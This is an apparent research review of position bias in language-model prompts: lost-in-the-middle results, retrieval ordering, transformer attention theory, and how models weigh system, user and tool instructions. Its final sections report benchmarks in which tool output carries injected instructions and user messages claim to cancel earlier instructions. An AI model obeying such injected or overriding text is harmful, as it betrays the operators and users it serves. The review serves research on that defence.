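Moving a fact within the prompt while keeping the question in place has almost no effect on some recent models. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-v3.2-chat copied out a stated fact almost perfectly from any depth. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the fact was exactly halfway through. Claude-4.5-haiku had the clearest U-shaped accuracy curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% when the fact was in the middle.

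The favoured end of the list also differs between models. *Lost at the End* (2026) found a primacy bias in models that answer questions about images using retrieved text, and cites earlier work in which the direction of the bias varied between families of text models. A developer therefore can't assume that the first or last place in the list is good for an untested model.

Training explains some of the variation. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the base model Hunyuan-A13B as it trained on more long text. The study measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. In inputs of 16K to 64K tokens, perplexity was particularly high for facts 30% to 80% of the way through, and further training reduced it substantially.

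It is less clear whether reasoning before answering helps. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) refers to reasoning models' low position bias. But three of Zhang and colleagues' four newer models had reasoning switched on, and the fourth, GLM-5.1, had it switched off. Among unanswered problems, there was no clear difference between the three models' losses in the middle and those of GLM-5.1.

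Headline figures for the effect can mislead because they often compare the best position with the worst. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested six model variants on patients' health records. Accuracy was 59.5% for answers located 20% to 30% of the way through a record and 37.6% for those at 70% to 80%, a gap of 22 points. But average accuracy differed by only 2 points between the middle of the record (43.2% for answers at 30% to 70%) and the rest (45.2%). The paper calls the curve U-shaped, although accuracy peaked away from the ends of the record and was lowest outside the middle.

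### How full the context window is

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take as input. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that studies disagreed about the lost-in-the-middle effect because they filled different fractions of this window. They placed a short relevant text at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of the window. They tested six open models with windows of 8K to 128K tokens, using these measures:

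$$\text{primacy} = \text{acc}_{\text{first}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}}, \qquad \text{recency} = \text{acc}_{\text{last}} - \text{acc}_{\text{middle}}$$

The lost-in-the-middle score is the sum of primacy and recency if both are positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a model scores 90% at the beginning, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end. Primacy is 20 points (90 − 70) and recency is 15 (85 − 70), so the score is 35. If a longer input lowers accuracy at the beginning to 65% and changes nothing else, primacy becomes −5 and the score drops to zero, even though the model is no better at using the middle.

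Veseli and colleagues found roughly this pattern. The lost-in-the-middle effect was strongest when the input filled no more than half of the context window. As the input filled more of the window, the advantage of the beginning faded while that of the end held up, until the best place for a text was as near the end as possible. With its window full, Llama-3-70B did best on reasoning questions when the text was at the end, next best when it was in the middle and worst when it was at the beginning. *HELMET* (2024) reports a similar pattern in inputs of up to 128K tokens. Models generally favoured the text nearest the end, and in long inputs they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start.

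The fraction of the window filled can't be the whole explanation, however, because the 2023 results include a counterexample. Liu and colleagues' 20-passage prompts averaged about 2,900 tokens, which filled roughly 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4K window but less than 20% of the 16K version's. The two versions' accuracy curves were almost identical, at 75.8% and 75.7% for the first position. If both products ran much the same network with different input limits, the advertised window may not be the one that matters. Veseli and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, since models see many more short texts than long ones.

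They also asked whether position affects finding a fact or reasoning with it. For each reasoning question, they wrote a second question that only required the model to find one of the facts involved. Depending on the model, accuracy on the yes-or-no reasoning questions was 72% to 82% when the model had answered the fact-finding question correctly, and 35% to 52% when it hadn't. When the model had answered the fact-finding question correctly, position made much less difference to its reasoning accuracy, and for some models almost none. Position bias in reasoning therefore seems to come largely from failing to find the relevant text.

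### Real search results

In most of these experiments, one passage matters and the rest are padding. A real search step often returns several useful passages, along with some that look useful and are not. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?*, studied how position changes the harm that such misleading passages do. They told a model to answer a question $q$ from a single irrelevant passage $p$, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage had no answer, and defined

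$$\text{distracting effect} = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A passage that scores above 0.8 is a hard distractor, because the model nearly always tries to extract an answer from it.

One of their examples asks when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The correct answer is 2002, the year of the Winter Games in Salt Lake City, and the second of five passages contains it. A hard distractor lists only the Summer Games held in the country, ending with Atlanta in 1996. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 1996 when this distractor was the fifth passage, but 2002 when the researchers moved it to third.

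Misleading passages, like useful ones, have more influence near the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. Across the questions in a controlled test, a hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36% to 44% near either end and 28% to 34% in the middle.

Cuconasu and colleagues then used the top five passages from real searches. They compared random order with the search ranking, the reversed ranking, and two orders designed around each model's position bias. One put the highest-ranked passages in the places where the model used passages best, and the other tried to keep distractors out of influential places. No order differed significantly from random for any of the four models. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.0% with random order, 71.7% with the better of the two designed orders, and 68.5% with the search ranking.

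Their explanation is that useful passages and hard distractors both tend to rank highly. More than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results from the better search systems. Moving the top-ranked passages to a favoured position therefore promotes both, and the gains and losses roughly cancel. That is plausible, but the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect anyway. Even in the controlled test with five passages and no hard distractors, Qwen's scores for the best and worst positions differed by less than four points.

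Document order didn't have a large average effect in longer lists either. In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 retrieved documents, in ranked, reversed and random order. Average accuracy was similar in all three orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the original ranking, while the other models did slightly better with the reversed order, which puts the highest-ranked document next to the question.

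Averages hide what happens to individual questions, so Cao and colleagues also computed a score for each question and number of documents:

$$\text{order robustness} = 1 - 2\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) across the three orders. If correctness is the same in all three orders, the score is 1. If it differs in one order, $\sigma$ is about 0.47 and the score is about 0.06. An average of 80% therefore means that whether the answer was right depended on the order in about one case in five, and 90% means about one in ten. All 11 models scored above 80%, and only GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

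Order can change the answers to many questions while hardly changing overall accuracy, because each order corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Choosing the best of the three orders for every question would have raised accuracy considerably, but that requires knowing which answers are right. Some of the changes are probably just instability, like the changed answers that harmless paraphrases caused in the medical exam test.

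Other work on retrieval gives mixed evidence. *Rank4Gen* (2026) compared different selections and orders of the top five documents and found substantial differences in performance, even when every document was relevant. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to the answer. The first documents contributed most when the documents were in ranked order and the prompt described them as ranked, but contributions were even across positions when the researchers shuffled the documents. An apparent bias towards the beginning may therefore occur only because the search step put the best documents there.

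### The question's own probability as a guide

If the best order differs from question to question, a developer needs some way to recognise it without knowing the answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a clue in the probability that the model assigns to the user's question. A language model can score any text this way, including text it didn't write. For a question $q$ placed after documents $c$, the pointwise mutual information is

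$$\text{PMI}(q, c) = \log \frac{p(q \mid c)}{p(q)}$$

PMI measures how much the documents raise the probability of the question. Reordering the documents can change $p(q \mid c)$ but not $p(q)$, so the order with the highest PMI is the one that makes the question most probable. For instance, a question about who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics is more probable after a passage about that prize. If the passage is somewhere the model makes little use of it, the question should be less probable, and the model should also be less likely to answer correctly.

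The researchers moved the passage containing the answer through a list of 20 and found that pointwise mutual information (PMI) and accuracy followed nearly the same U-shaped curve. When they moved a randomly chosen passage instead, both curves were flat. They also derived a formula, under strong simplifying assumptions, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the PMI plus another term. That term can also change with the order of the documents, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the order with the highest PMI is best.

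The PMI gauge worked best on models that were sensitive to order. With 20 documents, the base model Llama-3-8B answered 52.1% of questions correctly in the highest-PMI order and 46.9% in the lowest. The version trained to follow instructions scored 69.0% and 67.7%, and with 30 documents it did slightly better in the lowest-PMI order.

Twenty documents have more than two quintillion possible orders, so Liu, Qi and colleagues tried only the 20 that result from rotating the list and picked the one with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI). This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 47.7% with random order to 51.3%. Putting the passage with the answer first would have given 66.9%, so choosing by PMI achieved only a small part of that gain. On questions that need long explanations, the gains were under one percentage point. The method also requires the probabilities of the words in the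 prompt, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide.

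## Why do transformers favour the beginning and the end?

There are two main explanations. One is that a transformer's architecture gives the two ends of the prompt more influence even before training. The other is that models learn to favour the ends because training rewards them for using text there.

### Three parts that depend on position

Nearly all current language models use a causal mask, so the network updates the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones. Information therefore flows only towards the end of the prompt. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can draw on the first token's vector, which itself takes in nothing from other tokens.

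The mask favours early tokens because they have more routes to the final position. In a two-layer network with a three-token prompt, the vector at the third position produces the prediction. Token 1 can reach that position in the first layer, in the second layer, or by moving to position 2 in the first and then to position 3 in the second. Token 2 has two routes and token 3 has one.

Residual connections favour the end of the prompt. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so part of the last token's initial vector remains after the final layer.

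Positional encodings give attention information about the distance between two tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to that distance from each attention score. RoPE, which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that ALiBi's penalty weakens attention to distant tokens within a single layer. They show the same for RoPE if the model relies mainly on the slowly rotating parts of each vector, but the effect is much weaker because those parts rotate only about 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

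### The rollout model

Attention rollout is a simplified model of how these parts combine. It follows each token's contribution from layer to layer. Let $A^{(t)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $t$, where row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ puts on each token. Let $I$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged, and let $\lambda_t$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. Then

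$$R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad P = R^{(T)} \cdots R^{(2)} R^{(1)}$$

The last row of $P$ gives each token's influence on the next prediction, and its entries add up to one.

Suppose that in our three-token prompt every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can use:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Attention alone ($\lambda = 1$) produces primacy with no recency. Multiplying the last row of $A$ by $A$ gives token 1 a weight of ⅓ × (1 + ½ + ⅓) = 0.61, token 2 a weight of ⅓ × (½ + ⅓) = 0.28, and token 3 a weight of ⅓ × ⅓ = 0.11.

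With $\lambda = 0.5$, each layer keeps half of the old vector:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row of $R \times R$ is 0.32, 0.24, 0.44, which is a U. Other settings give other shapes:

| Attention | Layers | λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Even | 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
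| Even | 10 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| Even | 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Even | 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Halves with each step back | 2 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Halves with each step back | 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.62 |

Extra layers push influence towards the first token, and a smaller $\lambda$ keeps more of it at the last token. The last two rows include a distance penalty like ALiBi's. With attention alone, the penalty almost cancels the bias towards the beginning. With a residual connection as well, influence rises steadily towards the end instead of forming a U shape.

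### From collapse to a U

Wu and colleagues proved that the collapse in the third row of the table is general. In a network with a causal mask and no residual connections, all influence ends up on the first token as the number of layers grows. They assume that the matrices used to compute attention scores stay below a fixed size, and that the matrices that transform the content stay bounded when multiplied together. Under those conditions, every token that a position can draw on gets at least some small attention weight $\varepsilon$. Each layer therefore moves some influence towards the first token, and none can move away again, because the first position draws only on itself. After $t$ layers, the influence of token $j$ is at most

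$$C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

for some constant $C$ below one, and this shrinks to zero for every token except the first.

Real models with dozens of layers don't collapse like this. Herasimchyk and colleagues explain the discrepancy by putting the residual connections back and measuring $\lambda$ separately in each layer. If $X$ is the layer's input, $U$ is what attention adds and $Y = X + U$ is the sum, then

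$$\lambda = \frac{\|Y\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\|Y\|}$$

For instance, if the input has size 10, the attention update has size 2, and their sum has size 11, then $\lambda$ is 3/22, or about 0.14.

This correction cut the average mismatch with gradient influence from 0.62 to 0.09 across 30 combinations of model and text collection. Fixing $\lambda$ at one half gives 0.60, hardly better than attention alone, because most of the influence still moves to the first token over many layers, as the fourth row of the table shows.

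The theory depends on several assumptions and simplifications:

- It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and the normalisation steps that rescale vectors.
- It replaces each layer's attention with an average over many texts, so it describes a typical prompt and can't predict what happens in a particular one.
- It assumes that a later position never puts more total weight on any opening stretch of the prompt than an earlier position does. This was almost exactly true of the ALiBi models. In the RoPE models, 0.42% of comparisons broke the rule, by very small amounts.
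- For networks of unlimited depth, it also needs bounds like those of Wu and colleagues. Collapse then depends on whether the values of $\lambda$ add up to a finite total. If they do, later tokens keep some influence.

A good fit is weaker evidence when some of the inputs come from the same trained model. In a separate, more convincing test, the researchers strengthened or weakened the attention step in six models. In all 24 comparisons, rollout correctly predicted whether primacy and recency would rise or fall.

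Rahimi and colleagues measured the importance of each position in every layer of four models, using windows of ten words, and found that recency grew with depth while primacy faded. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern. This seems to contradict the account above, but they measured how much the vector at each position matters at a given layer, whereas rollout traces the prediction back to the original tokens. By the last layer, information from early tokens has already moved to the final position, which alone produces the prediction. Their measure of recency therefore has to rise towards the end of the network, even if the first token had a large influence.

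### The U before training

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, objects that measuring $\lambda$ in trained models can't separate the effect of wiring from the effect of learning. Chowdhury studies networks with random weights instead. Their attention scores are close to zero on average, so attention is close to even, as in our first example. For a long prompt, let $x$ run from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. With $H$ layers and no residual connections, influence follows

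$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, a token's influence on the output is the same at every position in the prompt. With two layers, it is 2.30 a tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

The full formula closely matched gradients in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model given 2,048 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random. The ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 before pretraining to about 1,000 afterwards, so pretraining didn't flatten the curve. Chowdhury calls the lost-in-the-middle effect "a structural inevitability" of deep models of this kind, but writes that training might overcome the bias and that these gradients don't directly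 measure whether a model can retrieve a fact.

Transformers' U-shaped bias toward the beginning and end of a prompt does not seem inevitable. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) concludes that neither causal masking nor residual connections alone force it. The paper derives conditions under which the bias does appear, and these depend on the model's parameters and on the text.

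The right-hand side of Chowdhury's curve also matches the experiments with documents poorly. The spike covers only the last token, and the curve never rises before it. A document placed just before the question would therefore have no more influence than one in the middle, and usually less. In the trained Qwen2 model, the spike had spread over the last 10% to 15% of the tokens. So if the last document in a list has an advantage, most of it probably comes from training or from positional encodings that favour nearby text.

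### What training rewards

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) argue in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* that models develop position bias by adapting to the tasks they are trained on. Some text requires information from anywhere in the input, and some mostly requires what came just before. To imitate these demands, the researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1B Llama model from scratch on two tasks from research on human memory, using lists of 64 random nouns.

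| Training task | What the model must produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free recall | All the words, in any order | Near-perfect recall, starting from the beginning of the list |
| Running span | The last one to seven words | Better recall of words nearer the end |
| Both | Both lists | U-shaped accuracy in GPT-2; near-perfect accuracy in Llama, which started recall from both ends |

The recency result is expected, because the running-span task only asks for words near the end. The primacy result is more interesting, because free recall rewards every position equally. But since accuracy is close to perfect, primacy here mostly describes which word the model produces first, and is little evidence that the model loses information.

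This explanation also depends on the model's architecture. In free recall tests, an older type of network that reads one token at a time also showed strong primacy, meaning it recalled early items better. T5, whose encoder can draw on text in both directions, recalled items from all positions about equally well and was equally likely to begin its recall at any position.

A small experiment by Wu and colleagues also suggests that training plays a part. They trained attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the beginning, and more strongly with more layers. They favoured both ends only when the match in the training data was always first or last, and only if they had positional encodings. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the network learned to favour the beginning but not the end.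 It is still unclear whether ordinary text has important material at both ends in the same way.

### Newer models that show almost no drop

Neither explanation fits recent results well. At 64K tokens, Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss for GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 when the maths problem was in the middle of the prompt and surrounded by solved problems. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, the losses were 18 to 50 points.

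The architecture was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference by itself. If the architecture makes the middle less influential, these models must be able to compensate when the surrounding text contains solved problems. Training that rewards the use of recent text wouldn't predict the difference either, unless models have also learned to answer the last open question they find. That is plausible for a chat assistant, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

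In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was highest when the answer was near either end of the document. When filling in a missing sentence, however, most models did best in the middle. The researchers think this was because the models matched surface wording and simple connecting words, not because they understood the middle better.

*Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* found that training can reduce the problem in Hunyuan-A13B without a change of architecture. But newer models aren't always better. In Zhang and colleagues' 8K prompts of solved problems, MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost fewer points in the middle than its predecessor on maths (8 against 12) but more on science questions (22 against 6). Three of the four newer models also use sparse attention, in which each position draws on only some earlier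 tokens, so changes in architecture may explain part of the improvement.

The best explanation of this evidence is that a model's architecture gives it a default bias, and training determines how much of that bias appears in its answers. This is still partly a guess. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. Measuring influence and accuracy in the same recent model, with both kinds of surrounding text, would be a good test.

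### Attention sinks

The first token often receives a very large share of attention regardless of its content, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in 4,096-token inputs, the last position often put more than half of its attention on the first token in all but the two lowest layers. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt for Llama 405B.

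Most of this attention has very little effect, even though it looks like extreme primacy. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero when the head has nothing useful to contribute. The head can get nearly the same result by putting its weight on a token whose value vector (the $W_V h_j$ in the attention formula) is close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the sequence.

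They argue that sinks help by keeping the vectors at different positions from blending together. When they changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's vectors without the opening marker.

Sinks may still contribute to primacy. Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers that contained strong sinks in their trained models. The advantage of the beginning disappeared and free recall got worse across the whole list, while performance on the running-span task didn't change significantly. Since they disrupted whole layers, they may also have removed other functions of those layers.

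An operator gains little from the attention sink itself. The first token in a chat prompt is normally a template marker, so the large attention weight falls on that marker and not on the operator's words.

### Influence does not decide a conflict

The influence profiles in this section measure only the size of an effect, averaged over ordinary text that contained no conflicts. Even in a single prompt, the model's answer can follow the source with less influence.

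Suppose the Harbour Travel assistant gives Tessel a probability of 0.55 and Corvane 0.45, and always picks the more likely airline:

| Prompt | Tessel | Corvane | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.55 | 0.45 | Tessel |
| Without the sponsorship lines | 0.95 | 0.05 | Tessel |
| Without Tessel's fare | 0.30 | 0.70 | Corvane |

Removing the sponsorship lines moves the probabilities by 0.40, while removing the fare moves them by 0.25. The sponsorship lines have more influence, but the answer follows the fare. Corvane could overtake Tessel if being at the beginning of the prompt gave the sponsorship lines a little more influence. The same boost probably wouldn't change the answer if Tessel's probability had started at 0.80.

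## Does the system message outrank the user?

Companies intend the system message to outrank the user, but whether it does depends heavily on the model. In tests with simple formatting conflicts, some older models followed the system message only about one time in ten. The best models of 2026 follow it more than nine times in ten on a broader benchmark. Even when a model follows the system message, the reason can be unrelated to the operator's authority.

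### The intended order

In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) credit Wallace and colleagues with formalising the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The hierarchy ranks the system message first, the user second and tool output last, and the model should follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict.

OpenAI ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, from highest to lowest authority. Nothing in a conversation can override the Root rules. The operator's instructions count as Developer, so they rank above the user's but below OpenAI's own rules. When instructions don't conflict, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to follow both developers and users, unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for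 a refusal or a safer answer.

Some policies in OpenAI's Model Spec rank low enough for a user to change them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them. The model should generally do so, even though a policy that ranks below the user's request discourages abuse.

Tool output is meant to inform the model rather than command it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes an early version of the rule that required the model to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool output as information. OpenAI relaxed this in October 2025, and a model may now treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, if a fare database returned an instruction to refresh old prices before quoting them, the assistant could follow it because that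 would help the customer. A request for the customer's details would not qualify.

An operator can also delegate authority explicitly. McCauley and colleagues give the example of a system message that requires the assistant to follow a permission checker's decision. The checker's output then has authority because the operator granted it, while a web page does not gain authority merely by describing itself as authoritative.

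### Six models and a simple conflict

Geng and colleagues tested whether models prioritize the system message over the user message when the task itself is easy. They took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added two contradictory instructions to each. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, next to the task. The six pairs of instructions included English versus French, capitals versus lowercase, and at least ten sentences versus fewer than five. They also tested each pair with the two instructions swapped.

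| Model | One instruction, no conflict | System instruction followed in a conflict | Same conflict, with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

The emphasis was a sentence in the system message saying that the model must always follow the constraint. It helped every model, but even GPT-4o failed in more than a third of cases. Longer, more realistic prompts without the emphasis raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance to only 41.0% and lowered GPT-4o's to 35.8%.

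The models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Llama-70B did so most often, in 20.3% of replies, and in those replies it followed the user more often than the system message (37.7% against 30.7%). GPT-4o pointed it out in 12.0% of replies. In those replies, it almost never followed the user alone, and about half the time it satisfied neither instruction.

### When obedience is only preference

A model that always writes prose will seem to obey any operator who asks for prose. To measure such preferences, Geng and colleagues put both instructions in the user message, in both orders, and computed

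$$\text{constraint bias} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{R_1 + R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the model follows each instruction. Suppose a model writes in lowercase 80% of the time, in capitals 10% of the time, and otherwise mixes them. Its bias is (80 − 10)/90, or 0.78. If the model ignores roles completely, an operator who asks for lowercase will see 80% compliance, and one who asks for capitals will see 10%.

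Real biases were often larger than 0.5. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, more sentences to fewer, and leaving out a keyword to including it. Other preferences varied by model. Qwen-7B strongly favoured answers under 50 words, while Llama-8B favoured answers over 300 words.

An operator who tests only one instruction can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much weight a model gives the system message. Harbour Travel's rule "Answer in one sentence" conflicts with the models' shared preference for more sentences, so it may fail even in a model that gives the system message some weight. A rule against using a certain word fits the models' preferences, so it may succeed even in a model that gives the system message no weight.

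### Appeals to authority, expertise and consensus

Geng and colleagues also compared the system role with kinds of authority common in ordinary text. They put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority. The table shows the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one of the two.

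| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social cue had more influence than the system role in every model. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social rankings from the huge amount of text used in pretraining, whereas they learn system and user roles mainly in later training.

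The social effect is easy to overestimate, though. The researchers varied both the order of the instructions and which one had the higher status, so a model that ignored status should score about 50%. Against that baseline, the CEO's status made little difference to Qwen-7B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to have followed the intern's instruction more often than the CEO's. Only the majority cue raised all three models clearly above 50%. Much of the gap in the first two rows is due to how rarely these models followed the system message.

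That low figure could reflect position as well as role, because the system instruction always came before the user's.

### What the system role adds

The system authority delta removes most of this ambiguity because it compares the same two instructions, in the same order, with and without the system role. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured it for eight models and found that the deltas fell into three groups. When the system and user messages conflicted, compliance with the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

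| Model | System authority delta | Effect of the system role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Strengthens the instruction |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Strengthens it |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Strengthens it |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | About none |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | About none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Weakens it |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Weakens it |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Weakens it |

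With the last three models, an operator would have done better to put the instruction at the start of the user message. One possible cause is training on conversations in which the user's latest request determines what the reply looks like, but this experiment can't test that.

Gemma-3-27B's near-zero delta has a simpler explanation. Its chat template has no separate system role and pastes the operator's text into the user's turn, so the two conditions give the model almost the same prompt. The model commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its replies, far more than any other model, but still chose between the two sides almost at random.

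In the Gemma 4 family, the delta rose with size, from −0.03 in the smallest model to +0.45 in the largest. Size alone doesn't guarantee a large gain, since the 70B Llama model was barely better than the 8B one.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried five wordings each for the conflicting system and user messages. A system message claiming absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 percentage points but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the user's message claimed to cancel earlier instructions, both Llama models followed the system message in at most 2% of cases. The three models with clearly positive deltas showed no comparable drop.

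### Can we see the winner inside the model?

A model that ignores the system message might fail to detect the conflict, or it might detect it and follow the user anyway. To investigate, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict an outcome from a network's internal vectors. The probes used Llama-3.1-8B's vector at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether its reply would follow the system message or the user.

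The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A fairer baseline is a classifier that used no information from inside the model, only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which instruction was in the system message. It reached 0.80. Probes for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b reached 0.95 and 0.93.

The probes detect something at least partly specific to the kind of instruction, and they don't seem to detect a general signal that the operator wins. Probes trained on one category of instruction and tested on another averaged 0.50 accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b.

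They then tried to change the outcome by steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it writes. They trained a separate probe for each of four conflicts, averaged the probes' directions, and added the result at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. This raised compliance with the system message from 0.132 to 0.530 among coherent replies. No single probe's direction came close to that at the strength they compared. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 0.156, so a direction that predicts well which source wins does not necessarily control the outcome.

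In some conflicts, the gain also depended on which instruction was in the system message. Steering worked in both directions for bulleted against numbered lists and for two opening greetings. For JSON against plain English, it worked when the operator wanted plain English (0.85) but had almost no effect when the operator wanted JSON. It also worked in only one direction for the tense conflict. In those last two cases, the vector may have been pushing the model towards a style of writing, regardless of who had asked for it. Part of the apparent success on tense came from the checker mistakenly counting some future-tense replies as present tense.

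*Who is In Charge?*, a 2025 paper by Zeng, also used probes to find an early internal signal of the conflict. But steering strengthened whichever instruction the model seemed to prefer, whether it came from the system message or the user, and even random vectors increased compliance. There is fairly good evidence that models register these conflicts, but researchers have not yet found a reliable internal mechanism for making a model favor the operator.

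### Recent models and instructions in tool output

McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, running each one five times. In some conflicts, the user asks for something the system message rules out, such as a forbidden word or a banned topic. In others, the user asks for an ordinary task, such as a summary of recent emails, and a tool returns text containing an instruction the user never gave. The model passes if it follows the higher-ranking source's requirement.

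Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. They averaged 84.6% for prioritizing the system message over the user and 69.6% for prioritizing the user over tool output. The table shows a selection. "Reasoning" means the model works through the problem before answering.

| Model | System over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
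| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B (reasoning) | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

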